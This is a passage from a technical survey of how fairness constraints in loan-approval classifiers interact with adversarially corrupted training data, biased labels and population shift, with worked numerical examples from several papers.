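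Konstantinov and Lampert prove upper bounds for simple learners, such as one that minimises error plus a weight times the gap, both measured on the corrupted data. These match the lower bounds only "up to constant factors", and the constants are large. For two equal groups and α = 1%, the upper bound on the excess gap is about 23 points, while the adversary is proven able to force at least 2. When one group makes up only 5% of the data, the upper bound exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

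### Repairing the damage with random decisions

In the earlier work's theorem, the forced loss of accuracy is of order α, and only the fairness gap grows out of proportion to α, unless the corrupted fraction is large compared with the smaller group. Blum and colleagues describe this result, not quite accurately, as a constant loss of accuracy that does not shrink as α shrinks.

A constant loss does arise if the classifier must satisfy the fairness constraint exactly on the corrupted data, which is the stricter rule that Blum and colleagues adopt. Suppose the bank has one classifier that is accurate and fair and another that refuses everybody. A handful of false records can make the accurate classifier look slightly unfair, which is enough to rule it out and leave only the one that refuses everybody.

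The proposed remedy is to add classifiers in between. Each new classifier usually follows an existing one but, with some probability p, ignores it and approves the applicant with probability q. The bank can set p and q separately for each group.

If a classifier approves half of each group and the 100 false records raise the measured approval rate in the 5% group to 58.4%, the bank can restore it to 50% by randomly refusing 14.4% of the group members it would have approved. That changes the decision for 7.2% of the group, or 0.36% of all applicants. False records can shift a small group's rate more, but correcting the rate then affects fewer people, and the two effects cancel out. The repair never changes more than α/(1 − α) of all decisions for each group, or 2.02% for two groups at α = 1%, which proves that the loss of accuracy under demographic parity is only of order α.

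But the result shows that demographic parity is robust only in accuracy. Among genuine applicants, the bank now approves 42.8% of the small group and 50% of the other, so closing the false gap has created a real one of 7.2 points. Konstantinov and Lampert measure the gap in the genuine population, so their finding about unfairness still stands.

Randomising decisions can improve accuracy under a fairness constraint even when the data are clean. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives a small example. Half of all applicants belong to group A, are indistinguishable to the classifier and have a 75% chance of repaying. The other half belong to group D, where half have a 50% chance of repaying and the rest never repay. A classifier that doesn't randomise must approve all of group A or none of it. Demographic parity requires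 equal approval rates, so the classifier must do the same for group D, and the error is 50% either way. If the bank instead approves a random half of group A and the better half of group D, demographic parity still holds and the error falls to 37.5%. Without a fairness constraint, random decisions never improve accuracy on clean data.

Agarwal and Deshpande also point out the practical drawback that a person who applies twice may get two different answers. A lender would find it hard to explain a refusal that depended on a random number.

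### Loss of accuracy under each constraint

Blum and colleagues work out the worst-case loss for several constraints, including predictive parity and minimax error, allowing random decisions throughout. Predictive parity requires the share of approved applicants who repay to be equal across groups. Minimax error is an objective that minimizes error in the group where it is highest, without requiring equality between groups. The figures in the last column come from the bounds and examples in this section.

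| Constraint | Worst-case loss | Size at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Order α | At most 2 points |
| Calibration in each group | Order α | About 1 point |
| Equal opportunity | Order √α | 5 points |
| Equalized odds | Constant | 50 points |
| Predictive parity | Constant | 50 points |
| Minimax error | Constant | Error in the smallest group reaches 50% |

Equal opportunity is harder to repair than demographic parity because the bank doesn't know which applicants will repay, so it cannot randomise among repayers alone. In an example from Blum and colleagues, a classifier approves 95% of a group's repayers, and an adversary then pushes the measured rate to 100%. They argue that returning to exactly 95% would require finding the few false records among many genuine ones, and that it may be easier to raise every other group to 100%.

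An adversary can do harm by raising a group's measured rate, but lowering it takes far fewer false records and does the bank more damage. To raise the rate from 95% to 99%, the adversary needs four false records for every genuine repayer in the group, and the bank can undo the change by refusing a few approved applicants at random. To lower the rate from 95% to 90%, the adversary needs only about six false records for every 100 genuine repayers. To get back to 95% with random approvals, the bank would then have to approve half the people it now refuses, including half the defaulters it correctly refused.

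The proof that the loss can reach order √α uses this downward attack. Suppose group B makes up 10% of applicants, half of each group would repay, and the bank has a perfect classifier. Of 10,000 records, 9,900 are genuine, including 495 repayers and 495 defaulters from group B. The adversary supplies the other 100, which look exactly like group B's defaulters but are labeled as having repaid. The perfect classifier now appears to approve only 495 of 595 repayers in group B, or 83.2%, compared with 100% in group A.

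The bank can close this false gap by approving everyone in group B, which makes it wrong about 5% of all applicants, or by refusing 16.8% of group A's repayers, which makes it wrong about 7.6%. No combination of the two brings the error rate below 5%, so corrupting 1% of the records lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points. If α were 0.01% and group B made up 1% of applicants, accuracy would fall by about half a point, which is fifty times the corrupted fraction.

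A simple attack can do far more harm under equalized odds. Suppose group B makes up only 1% of applicants, and the adversary copies every record in the group and reverses the label on the copy. Each profile in group B now appears once as a repayer and once as a defaulter, so any classifier, random or not, approves the same share of the group's apparent repayers as of its apparent defaulters. Equalized odds then requires the same in group A. If half of group A would repay, the bank misjudges half of the group, even if it could have judged everyone in it correctly. Without the constraint, the same attack would have lowered overall accuracy by about half a percentage point.

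The duplication argument also works against predictive parity. Exactly half the people the bank approves in group B appear to repay, so the same must be true in group A, and the only ways to achieve this leave group A's error at 50%. Accuracy parity fails similarly because every classifier appears to be wrong about half of group B. For minimax error, which Blum and colleagues treat only informally, the adversary instead ruins the classifier for the small group, and no choice of objective can recover the information lost from the data.

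The bank can keep its scores calibrated after an attack because it can correct each group's scores separately. Suppose the classifier gives some members of group B a 70% chance of repaying, and after the attack only 60% of the records with that score show repayment. The bank changes the score to 60% for group B and leaves group A's scores unchanged. In each score band, the correction is no larger than the fraction of false records, so the corrections average at most about α over the population. After a duplication attack, everyone in group B would get a score of 50%, and group A's scores would not change.

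When Blum and colleagues also require that both groups receive each score equally often, the loss becomes constant again. Everyone in group B has a score of 50%, so everyone in group A must too. The adversary exploits this link between the groups. Demographic parity also links them, but the bank can reach any approval rate by approving people at random, even in a group whose labels have become meaningless.

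### A minimum group size

The constant losses arise only when a group is about as small as the corrupted fraction of the data. If group B made up 20% of applicants, an adversary who controlled 1% of the records could duplicate only about one in twenty of its members. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, show how a bank benefits if it can assume that no group is tiny.

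Their adversary changes only applicants' recorded groups, as might happen through misreporting or software that guesses race from names. It is stronger than the malicious-noise adversary in one respect, because it sees the whole data set and picks which records to alter, up to a fraction η. The fairness constraint requires the lowest group's rate divided by the highest group's rate to be at least some threshold, such as 0.8.

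The key assumption is that, for each group, at least a share λ of all applicants belong to that group and are approved by the best fair classifier. If the smallest group makes up 20% of applicants and the classifier approves at least half of it, λ can be 10%. The learner changes ordinary fair training in two ways. It relaxes the fairness threshold slightly, so that false group labels cannot disqualify the best fair classifier. It also rejects any classifier that approves too few people in some group, because a few altered records could distort that group's rate.

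With enough data, the resulting classifier's error is within 2η of the best fair classifier's, and its fairness ratio falls short of the threshold by at most about 8η × threshold/(λ − 2η). The error bound is 2η because altering a fraction η of the records changes any classifier's measured error by at most η, which can make the chosen classifier look better than it is by η and the best one look worse by η.

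The fairness guarantee is much weaker than the accuracy guarantee. With λ at 10% and a threshold of 0.8, the guaranteed ratio is about 0.73 if the adversary alters 0.1% of the group labels, and there is no guarantee if the adversary alters 1%. The weakness comes partly from loose analysis, but Celis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the η/λ dependence by more than a constant factor without a large loss of accuracy.

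Without the assumption, for any η above zero and a threshold of 0.8, no algorithm that chooses from a reasonably rich set of classifiers can guarantee both an error within 50 percentage points of the best and a ratio above 0.5. In a test on synthetic data with 5% of group labels altered, a method designed for random labelling mistakes fell from 100% accuracy to 80%, while the paper's method stayed above 99%.

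The guarantee covers most common rate constraints, including predictive parity, and extends to an adversary who can also rewrite features and repayment outcomes. So the constant loss for predictive parity in the table comes from combining the constraint with very small groups and requiring exact equality on corrupted data, rather than from the constraint alone. Banks can easily avoid requiring exact equality, but small groups are harder to avoid, especially if banks want to protect people defined by several characteristics at once.

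### Fairness definitions that produce robust learners

In the results so far, fairness constraints at best do no harm. But Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proves that multiaccuracy, the requirement that predictions be right on average in each of many groups, is itself a form of optimal robustness.

The proof concerns agnostic noise, in which the adversary can change labels but not features. Write labels as y = +1 for repaid and −1 for defaulted. Let the model give each applicant a score s between −1 and +1, and approve with probability (1 + s)/2. The true rule, c, is one of a known set of candidates, but the bank doesn't know which. For any candidate c:

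share of labels that disagree with c = (1 − average of c·y)/2

share of the model's decisions that disagree with c = (1 − average of c·s)/2

If c is the true rule, the first quantity is the fraction of labels the adversary must have changed. An optimal learner keeps the second quantity no larger than the first, plus a small tolerance ε, for every candidate at once. Rearranging gives

average of c·(y − s) ≤ 2ε for every candidate c

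which is the definition of multiaccuracy, with the candidate rules in place of the groups. A model has one property exactly when it has the other. The resulting error is at most the corrupted fraction plus ε, whereas a learner without random decisions can do no better than twice the corrupted fraction in the worst case.

For malicious noise, the best possible error with random decisions is half of α/(1 − α). In the example of the self-employed applicants, if the bank tosses a coin for each of them, it is wrong about half of them whichever rule is true, so its error is 0.5% instead of a possible 1.01%. Blanc proves that a learner can achieve this error in general with a reasonable amount of data, a question that had been open since 1999. One such learner starts with a model that is multiaccurate and also calibrated over the whole population, then adjusts its scores.

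The adjustment is necessary because the two kinds of noise require different decisions. Suppose all applicants look alike and two-thirds of the records show repayment. Under agnostic noise, the adversary has changed either one-third or two-thirds of the labels, and the optimal learner approves with probability two-thirds. Under malicious noise, if applicants really repay, the adversary wrote a third of the records, and the best achievable error is ½ × (1/3)/(2/3), or 25%. To achieve this, the bank must approve with probability at least three-quarters. A calibrated, multiaccurate model would predict two-thirds, and the adjustment moves that prediction further from one half.

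Blanc calls this route "overkill" because a more direct algorithm needs less data. Fairness properties are thus enough to produce an optimal malicious-noise learner, but a bank that cared only about robustness would have no reason to use them. Blanc also partly answers the complaint about inconsistent decisions. If no single profile is common among applicants, the bank can toss the coin once for each profile and reuse the result, with little loss of accuracy.

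*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) finds multiaccuracy rather weak as a basis for learning unless calibration over the whole population is added. This is compatible with Blanc's more favorable result because the two concern different errors. Blanc measures error against the true rule, before the adversary changed any labels, while agnostic learning is more often judged by agreement with the labels as they stand. If the true rule disagrees with a quarter of the labels, a multiaccurate model may disagree with the rule on another quarter of applicants. It could then disagree with half the labels, as random guessing would.

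### Correct within each group, or equal between groups

Multiaccuracy and calibration compare each group's predictions with that group's own records. Satisfying them means making predictions more accurate, which is also the goal of robust learning, and corrupting one group's data gives no reason to change the predictions for another. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity instead compare one group with another, so a classifier can satisfy them by performing worse on the larger group. An adversary can exploit this by corrupting a small group's data.

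Blanc's equivalence supports the idea of mutual reinforcement only under certain conditions. Multiaccuracy protects a group only if the collection that defines the constraint includes that group, and a set of plausible lending rules may leave it out. As with the other constraints, the protection is also weaker for small groups. With a tolerance of 0.01 on the scale from −1 to +1, the average predicted chance of repayment can be off by 1 percentage point in a group that makes up half the population, and by 10 points in a group that makes up 5%.

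More seriously, the model is multiaccurate with respect to the corrupted labels. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the data and 40% of its members would repay. An adversary can relabel all of those members as defaulters by changing 2% of all labels. A multiaccurate model will then predict that almost everyone in the group defaults. Its overall error is as robust as any model's can be, but it refuses nearly every member of the group who would have repaid. Under equalized odds, the harm would have fallen on both groups. Blum and colleagues note that this can be deliberate, because poor results for both groups give the bank a reason to collect better data.

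## Proofs about biased data and changed populations: when a fairness constraint helps

The adversary in the previous section could write whatever false records did the most damage, but ordinary bias in data is less flexible. If it hides or mislabels one group's good borrowers regardless of their other characteristics, a suitable fairness constraint can make the trained model more accurate on real applicants. Similar results hold when the mix of groups changes between training and use. All these proofs depend on assumptions about what the bias or shift does not change, and when those assumptions fail, the same constraint can do harm.

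### A group whose repayers are missing from the data

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B, where only group B's records are biased. Each group has a best possible rule, its Bayes-optimal classifier, and both rules approve the same share of their group for loans. A fixed fraction of the people a rule would approve default, and the same fraction of those it would refuse repay. The bias comes from deleting each of group B's repayers from the training data with some fixed probability.

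In Blum and Stangl's illustration, the best rule approves half the group, one-third of labels contradict it, and only one-third of the repayers survive. For 1,800 members of group B, the counts are:

| Best rule's decision | Repayers, true | Defaulters, true | Repayers, surviving | Defaulters, surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 600 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| Refuse | 300 | 600 | 100 | 600 |

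Two-thirds of the people the best rule approves repay, but only 40% of those in the surviving records do. On those records, the best rule makes 400 errors, while refusing everyone in group B makes only 300. An unconstrained learner therefore refuses the whole group. Among real applicants, that policy makes the wrong decision for half of group B, compared with a third under the best rule.

The equal opportunity constraint prevents this mistake. The best rule approves two-thirds of group B's repayers, both in the true population (600 of 900) and in the biased data (200 of 300), and it approves two-thirds of group A's repayers too. Group B's rate stays the same because the bias removes the same fraction of repayers on each side of the decision boundary. The best rule therefore still satisfies the constraint on the biased data, whereas a bank that refused everyone in group B would also have to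 refuse every repayer in group A.

Whether a learner would accept that bargain depends on the sizes of the groups. Refusing everyone saves 100 apparent errors for every 1,800 true members of group B. In group A it raises the error rate from a third to a half, which costs 300 errors for every 1,800 members. The learner keeps the best rule as long as group A is more than a third the size of group B, or in other words while group B is under three-quarters of the population. Blum and Stangl's general condition is

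(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β − η] > 0

where r is group B's share of the population, η the fraction of labels that contradict the best rule, and β the fraction of group B's repayers who survive. With η and β both at one-third it becomes (1 − r)/3 − r/9 > 0, so r must be below 3/4. If η is below a third and group B is less than half the population, the constraint recovers the best rule however few repayers survive, provided some do.

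If group B makes up more than three-quarters of the population, the constraint causes the bank to make more errors. At 80%, an unconstrained bank would still judge group A properly and would be wrong about 46.7% of real applicants. The constrained bank would refuse everyone and be wrong about 50%.

### The assumption of equal repayment rates

The proof assumes unlimited data, a classifier that may treat the groups differently, and labels that are equally likely to contradict the best rule for every input. Its most important assumption is that the two groups truly repay at the same rate.

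Suppose instead that the best rule approved half of group A but only a quarter of group B, with a third of labels still contradicting it. The rule would approve 67% of group A's repayers and 40% of group B's. Because these rates differ, equal opportunity would exclude it even if the data were perfect. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) makes the general point that the most accurate classifier for a population may violate fairness constraints, in which case no method that enforces those constraints exactly can recover it.

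Blum and Stangl accept that equal rates are not realistic everywhere. They defend the assumption with cases such as alleged crimes for which arrest rates differ greatly between groups but offence rates are similar. In the lending example, group B's true repayment rate is 50%, but its rate in the surviving records is 25%. A bank that sees 50% in one group and 25% in the other can't tell from those records alone whether repayers are missing or the second group repays less. To check the assumption, it needs outside evidence, such as a period in which it lent to everyone.

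### Missing records and wrong labels

Blum and Stangl also consider a biased labeller, who marks a fraction ν of group B's repayers as defaulters. In their most general model some repayers and some defaulters go missing, and the labeller then mislabels some of the repayers who are left. If β₊ and β₋ are the fractions of repayers and defaulters who survive, equal opportunity recovers the best rule when

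(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

The upper inequality means that refusing everyone has a higher error on the biased data than the best rule does, and the lower one means the same for approving everyone. This error changes linearly between the best rule and each extreme, so the rules in between need no separate check. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and fewer than a third of labels contradict the best rule, both inequalities hold for any amount of bias short of deleting or mislabelling every repayer.

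Other interventions recover the best rule in fewer situations:

| Intervention | Repayers missing | Repayers mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, under the conditions | Yes, under the conditions | Yes, under the conditions |
| Equalized odds | Yes, under the same conditions | No | No |
| Reweighting group B | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Demographic parity | No | Yes, under similar conditions | Not in general |

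Equalized odds fails when labels are wrong because approving a repayer who is mislabelled as a defaulter counts as a false positive. Suppose group B has 100 repayers and 100 defaulters, and a labeller marks 20 of the repayers as defaulters. A perfect rule, which approves every true repayer and no true defaulter, then appears to approve 20 of 120 defaulters, a false-positive rate of 17%. Its rate in group A, where no repayers are mislabelled, is zero, so the constraint excludes it.

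Reweighting is simpler than a constraint when it works. In the example with missing repayers, the bank could restore the true proportions by counting each surviving repayer in group B three times. But it has to know what kind of bias the data has. Suppose group B has 200 repayers and 600 defaulters, and some rule separates them perfectly. If 400 of the defaulters go missing and a labeller marks 100 of the repayers as defaulters, 400 records remain, of which 100 show repayment. The apparent repayment rate is 25%, which is the true rate, so reweighting changes nothing. But because half the repayers are now labelled as defaulters, refusing the whole group looks exactly as accurate as using the perfect rule. An equal opportunity constraint would still favour the perfect rule.

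When repayers are missing from the data, demographic parity doesn't recover the best rule exactly, because that rule approves 500 of group B's 1,200 surviving records, or 42%, compared with 50% of group A. To close this false gap, the bank must approve some people in group B whom it should refuse. If group B is a third of the population, the best classifier under demographic parity is wrong about 34.1% of real applicants, compared with 33.3% for the best rule and 38.9% for the unconstrained model. The constraint therefore still removes most of the extra error caused by the missing data.

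Blum and Stangl also rule out demographic parity for mislabelled repayers, which seems wrong. Changing a label does not change how many people a rule approves, so the best rule still satisfies parity when no records are missing. Sharma and Deshpande (2024) make the opposite mistake in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* They give exact conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best rule, but their proof assumes that missing records do not change approval rates. The conditions are correct when wrong labels are the only bias. When repayers are missing, the conditions imply that parity recovers the best rule in the example above, but the count of 500 in 1,200 shows that it cannot.

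### Why recovery works, and how far it extends

For equal opportunity, Sharma and Deshpande prove that Blum and Stangl's two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. Their method also makes it easier to see why the constraint helps. Bias changes applicants' apparent chances of repaying but not their order within each group. In the example, a true chance of two-thirds looks like 40%, and a true chance of one-third looks like 14%. An unconstrained learner that approves anyone above an apparent 50% in effect requires a true chance of 75%, which nobody in group B has. The constraint lowers that threshold. It doesn't need to lower it to exactly 50%, because nobody's true chance lies between one-third and two-thirds, so every threshold in that range produces the same decisions.

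Real applicants don't leave such a convenient gap. Sharma and Deshpande relax the assumption in several ways:

- The fraction of labels contradicting the best rule may vary from one kind of applicant to another, up to a limit δ below one-half, if the groups still repay at equal rates. The inequalities, with δ in place of η, are then sufficient.
- For any population at all, they compare the constrained model with a classifier that may decline to decide. That classifier abstains on everyone whose chance of repaying is between δ and 1 − δ. If it satisfies equal opportunity among the people it does judge, the constrained model trained on biased data makes the same decisions about them. A larger gap between the clear cases makes recovery easier but leaves more people without a guarantee.
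- For any family of classifiers, recovery is possible if the best member of the family stays best when repayment chances are slightly distorted, by up to ε. But repayers and defaulters must then survive at nearly the same rate. With ε at 5%, if 20% of group B's defaulters survive, between 19% and 21% of its repayers must survive too.

The last result holds even if a bank loses most of a group's records, but only if it loses repayers' and defaulters' records at almost the same rate. It therefore doesn't cover the example at the start of this section, in which repayers' records survive a third as often as defaulters' records.

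Bias can also recur each time the bank collects data. If two successive filters each delete two-thirds of group B's repayers, only a ninth remain, and the maximum share of the population that group B can make up falls from 75% to 56%. As the filtering repeats indefinitely, this maximum approaches 50%, consistent with Sharma and Deshpande's condition for that case.

### Populations with a different mix of groups

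A training set can also misrepresent a population by including too few people from one group, even if every record is genuine. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021) ask when a fairness constraint helps a model trained on such data. They assume that any given classifier's error rate within each group is the same in training and in use, so that only the groups' proportions change.

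Their simplest case is a constraint close to accuracy parity. Suppose the unconstrained model errs on 10% of group A and 30% of group B, and the constrained one errs on 18% of each. If group A makes up 80% of applicants, as in training, the unconstrained model's overall error is 14% and the constraint costs 4 points. If the bank moves to a town where the groups are equal in size, the unconstrained error rises to 20% and the constraint saves 2 points. The constrained model's error is 18% in every town. Enforcing fairness helps exactly when group A's share in the new population is below

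(B's unconstrained error − common fair error) / (B's unconstrained error − A's unconstrained error)

which is 12/20, or 60%, in this example. At exactly 60% the constraint makes no difference, and above that it does harm. If the learner achieved parity by making both groups worse, with a common error of 32%, the threshold would be negative and no change in the mix could make the constraint worthwhile.

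Maity and colleagues also work out when the constrained learner finds the best classifier for the new population. One requirement is that this classifier itself be fair. If it is, accuracy parity succeeds whatever each group's share of the training data was. A classifier with equal error in both groups has the same overall error for any mix of them, so the fair classifiers rank in the same order on the training data as in the new population.

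Under a constraint like equalized odds, a fair classifier has the same error rate among repayers in both groups, and the same error rate among defaulters in both groups. Its overall error therefore depends on the share of repayers but not on which group they come from. This means the constraint cancels the effect of any change in the groups' shares among repayers and among defaulters, provided the overall share of repayers is the same in both populations. If that share changes too, the constraint recovers the best classifier only if the change is too small to alter which fair classifier has the lowest error. Blum and Stangl's missing repayers are a change of this kind, and their limit of three-quarters is the point at which refusing everyone starts to beat the best rule. In the example of the bank with 80% of its applicants in group B, the constraint does harm even though the best classifier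 is fair.

Maity and colleagues tested the equalized-odds result on simulated data with two groups and two labels. The new population was split evenly among the four combinations of group and label. In the training data, the labels stayed balanced but the smaller group's share ranged from 2% to 50%. The constrained classifier's accuracy on the new population hardly changed over this range. It was higher than the baseline's except when the groups were equal in training, where the two matched. With the smaller group at 2%, the baseline got one of the four combinations entirely wrong, and its accuracy was close to 75%. On data with the training mix, however, the baseline could beat the constrained classifier when the smaller group made up 20% or less of the data.

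They repeated the comparison on the Adult Income data and on COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether US defendants will reoffend. For COMPAS, they used four groups defined by sex and race. To create the new population, they resampled the test records so that every group was equally common and the share of each label stayed the same.

| Data | Model | Accuracy, original mix | Accuracy, equal groups |
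|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Baseline | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| COMPAS | Equalized odds | 66.0% | 65.2% |
| Adult | Baseline | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| Adult | Equalized odds | 84.3% | 85.2% |

In both data sets, the constraint lowers accuracy on the original mix and raises it on the equal mix, as the theory predicts. The gain is 1.8 points on COMPAS, somewhat more than the reported variation over 100 random splits, and 0.4 points on Adult, no larger than the variation. Because the experimenters created the shift by resampling, the key assumption about error within groups held by design. The test shows that the mechanism works on real records, but not how often real populations change in this way.

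### Spurious correlations and the direction of cause

The arithmetic that protects a fair classifier from a new mix of groups can also protect it from a spurious correlation. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, show that this depends on what causes what. They consider a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays at a hospital where sex and pneumonia happen to be correlated, perhaps because of how patients are referred:

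```
pneumonia --> signs in the lungs --> X-ray image <-- sex
pneumonia <- - - - - correlated - - - - -> sex
```

The prediction is "anti-causal" because the label, pneumonia, causes the features in the image. Sex also affects the image, so a model can use signs of sex as a shortcut when sex and pneumonia are correlated. That correlation may be different at another hospital, but the solid arrows stay the same. Each of the four combinations of sex and disease, such as women with pneumonia, still produces the same kinds of image. The model's error rate within each combination therefore stays the same, and only the share of patients in each combination changes.

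Suppose half of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, and women are 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. A model that uses sex as a predictor might misclassify 5% of sick women and healthy men but 40% of sick men and healthy women. Its error rate is 8.5% at this hospital and 36.5% at one where women are 10% of the sick and 90% of the healthy. A model that misclassifies 15% of each of these four groups satisfies equalized odds, and its error rate is 15% at both hospitals.

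For yes-or-no decisions, suppose the proportion of each sex can change freely among the sick and among the healthy. A model's overall error then stays constant if and only if its error rates are equal for the two sexes within each label, which is equalized odds. Makar and D'Amour study scores and use a stricter requirement called separation, which means that scores have the same distribution for both sexes among patients with the same true label. They prove that separation keeps the average loss constant under these shifts, and that the most accurate model with constant loss satisfies separation.

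The second proof assumes that the signs of pneumonia can be recovered from the image without using the patient's sex. Makar and D'Amour also hold the overall rate of pneumonia fixed, and the training data must include every combination of sex and disease. Even then, a robust model is less accurate at the original hospital, because the shortcut improves accuracy there.

Demographic parity has no such connection with robustness. At the hospital where most of the sick are women, the model with 15% error everywhere flags 78% of women and 22% of men. Closing that gap, as demographic parity requires, would mean missing more sick women or flagging more healthy men. Makar and D'Amour prove that the best constant-loss model violates demographic parity whenever sex and pneumonia are correlated.

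The link with equalized odds breaks if the features cause the label. Consider a model that predicts heart disease from smoking:

```
sex --> smoking --> heart disease
```

Suppose 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers develop the disease, whatever their sex. A model that flags every smoker is wrong for 20% of people, and that error rate stays the same if more women start smoking or more men quit. The model is therefore perfectly robust by the measure used for the X-rays. But if 50% of men and 20% of women smoke, it flags 80% of the men who develop the disease and only 50% of the women who do. A classifier that uses only smoking status can equalise those rates only by ignoring smoking, which leaves it with no predictive value.

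When women's smoking habits change, the proportion of women with heart disease who smoke changes, and so does the model's error rate in that subgroup. In the X-ray diagram, the corresponding error rate stayed fixed. Makar and D'Amour cite work by Veitch and colleagues in which, for some problems where features cause the label, a requirement like demographic parity is the one compatible with robustness. Makar and D'Amour's account of the best robust model also needs changing if group membership affects how the disease looks, as when a heart condition shows up differently in the electrocardiograms of children and adults.

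Makar and D'Amour tested the theory on 21,232 X-ray studies from the public CheXpert data set, keeping only patients with pneumonia or with no finding. They sampled the training data so that 30% of patients had pneumonia, 90% of those with pneumonia were women and 90% of those without it were men. They then compared four neural networks on six test sets that varied both 90% shares from 10% to 95%. One network had no constraint. The other three had a penalty for differences between the sexes in the network's internal representation of the images. The first applied the penalty within each label, to enforce separation directly. The second applied it across all patients, to enforce demographic parity. The third applied it across all patients after reweighting them to remove the correlation between sex and disease.

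The unconstrained network ranked patients best when the test data resembled the training data, but its performance fell fastest as the correlation weakened and reversed. The demographic-parity network learned the opposite dependence on sex. The reweighted network did worse than the unconstrained one on test data similar to the training data, but did best on the least similar test sets. It also came closer to equalized odds than the network trained directly for separation.

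That last result makes sense given how few men with pneumonia were in each training batch. A batch of 64 X-rays included, on average, about 19 patients with pneumonia, only two of whom were men. A penalty that compares sick men with sick women is very noisy when it uses only two men. Reweighting avoids splitting the batch by label, but it counts each sick man 6.6 times and each sick woman 0.38 times, so a few patients account for much of the total weight. The experiment supports the theory for a correlation that the researchers created by sampling, which guaranteed that the shift met the upper diagram's assumptions.

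### How far a fairness gap can grow

Chen and colleagues prove limits on how much any classifier's fairness gap can grow when the population changes by a limited amount.

Under label shift, the equal-opportunity and equalized-odds gaps don't change, but the demographic-parity gap can grow. For two groups,

new gap ≤ old gap + sum over groups of (change in repayment rate × |true-positive rate − false-positive rate|)

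In the recession example from the opening section, the bank approved 90% of group B's repayers and 30% of its defaulters, and the group's repayment rate fell by 20 points. The formula limits the gap's growth to 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 points, and the gap grew by exactly that much, from 8 points to 20. The formula is much less accurate when both groups' repayment rates move together. If group A's rate had also fallen by 20 points, the limit on the gap would have been 34 points, but the actual gap would have been 6, because both approval rates would have fallen.

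Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and guarantees of fairness. A classifier that separates repayers from defaulters well approves repayers at a much higher rate, so its overall approval rate closely follows changes in the repayment rate. A classifier that approves applicants at random approves both at the same rate, so changes in repayment don't affect its gap in approval rates between groups. The trade-off applies to demographic parity under label shift and is not an argument against accurate classifiers in general.

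For covariate shift, give each kind of applicant a weight equal to its frequency in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one. Then

new gap ≤ old gap + sum over groups of √(approval rate × (1 − approval rate) × variance of the weights)

The change in a group's approval rate is the covariance between the bank's decisions and the weights, so it cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. This limit is highest for approval rates near one-half. For example, if half of a group's applicants become 20% more common and the other half 20% less common, the variance of the weights is 0.04. The approval rate could then move by up to 10 percentage points if the bank approves half the group, but by at most 4.4 points if it approves 5%.

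A fairness constraint shrinks the old gap in these formulas. It affects the growth term only indirectly, by changing approval rates or accuracy, and may increase that term. Chen and colleagues compared the limits with the behaviour of income classifiers on about 1.6 million US census records, where neither the label-shift nor the covariate-shift assumption held exactly. Changes within states between 2014 and 2018 looked more like label shift, and the limit was above the true change and of the same order of magnitude. Covariate shift better described the differences when models were moved between states, and there the demographic-parity limit was useful only for some decision thresholds.

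### Multicalibration across many populations

A bank that plans to use its model in many towns would like a guarantee that holds without knowing the towns in advance. Kim and colleagues found in *Universal Adaptability* (PNAS, 2022) that multicalibration provides such a guarantee for predicted averages under covariate shift.

Suppose half of the bank's applicants are under 30, and 60% of them repay, compared with 80% of older applicants. A model that predicts 70% for everybody is right on average. In a town where 80% of applicants are under 30, it still predicts 70%, but the true rate is 64%. A model whose average predictions are right within each age group predicts 64% on average there, because its errors cancel within each group and therefore in any mixture of the two.

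With the same weights as before, the model's average error in the new population equals the average of weight × (outcome − prediction) in the old population. Multiaccuracy makes this average close to zero for every weighting built from the groups in its collection, so one trained model has an average error close to zero in every population that differs from the original by such a weighting. If the collection doesn't cover the true weights, the predicted average is off by at most the root-mean-square difference between the true weights and the nearest weighting it does cover, plus the model's tolerance. Multicalibration is stricter, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which it also carries over to the new population.

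The usual alternative is propensity scoring. A statistician estimates how likely each kind of person is to appear in the new population, then uses those estimates to reweight the old data. This calculation has to be repeated for each new population. *Multicalibration Boosting* reports that Kim and colleagues, and Ye and Li in a 2025 follow-up, found that multicalibrated predictors did about as well as propensity scoring and often better, both overall and within subgroups.

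The guarantee covers average predictions, so a lender could correctly estimate how many people in a town will repay and still approve groups there at very different rates. It also holds only if people with the same features remain as likely to repay as before. If a recession cut repayment among the under-30s from 60% to 40%, the model would be wrong in every town. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) studies this harder kind of shift.

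## Experiments with altered inputs

The theorem that fairness moves the decision boundary towards denser parts of the population applies to classifiers with one feature and one threshold, where the groups coincide with the label. Tran and colleagues also tested the idea on image-recognition networks with millions of parameters. They found an effect in the same direction, though apparently much smaller than in the worked example with K = 5. In an experiment on census records, where the groups are men and women and the label is income, a fairness constraint reduced accuracy but did not make attacks more damaging.

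### Image networks with a fairness penalty

The image experiments used three data sets. UTKFace has more than 20,000 photographs of faces, which the networks sorted into five ethnic categories or, in a separate task, nine age bands. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of object and animal, and Fashion-MNIST has greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing. Tran and colleagues trained a small six-layer network and two much larger standard networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-13. They left VGG-13 out of the Fashion-MNIST tests because the pictures are too small for it.

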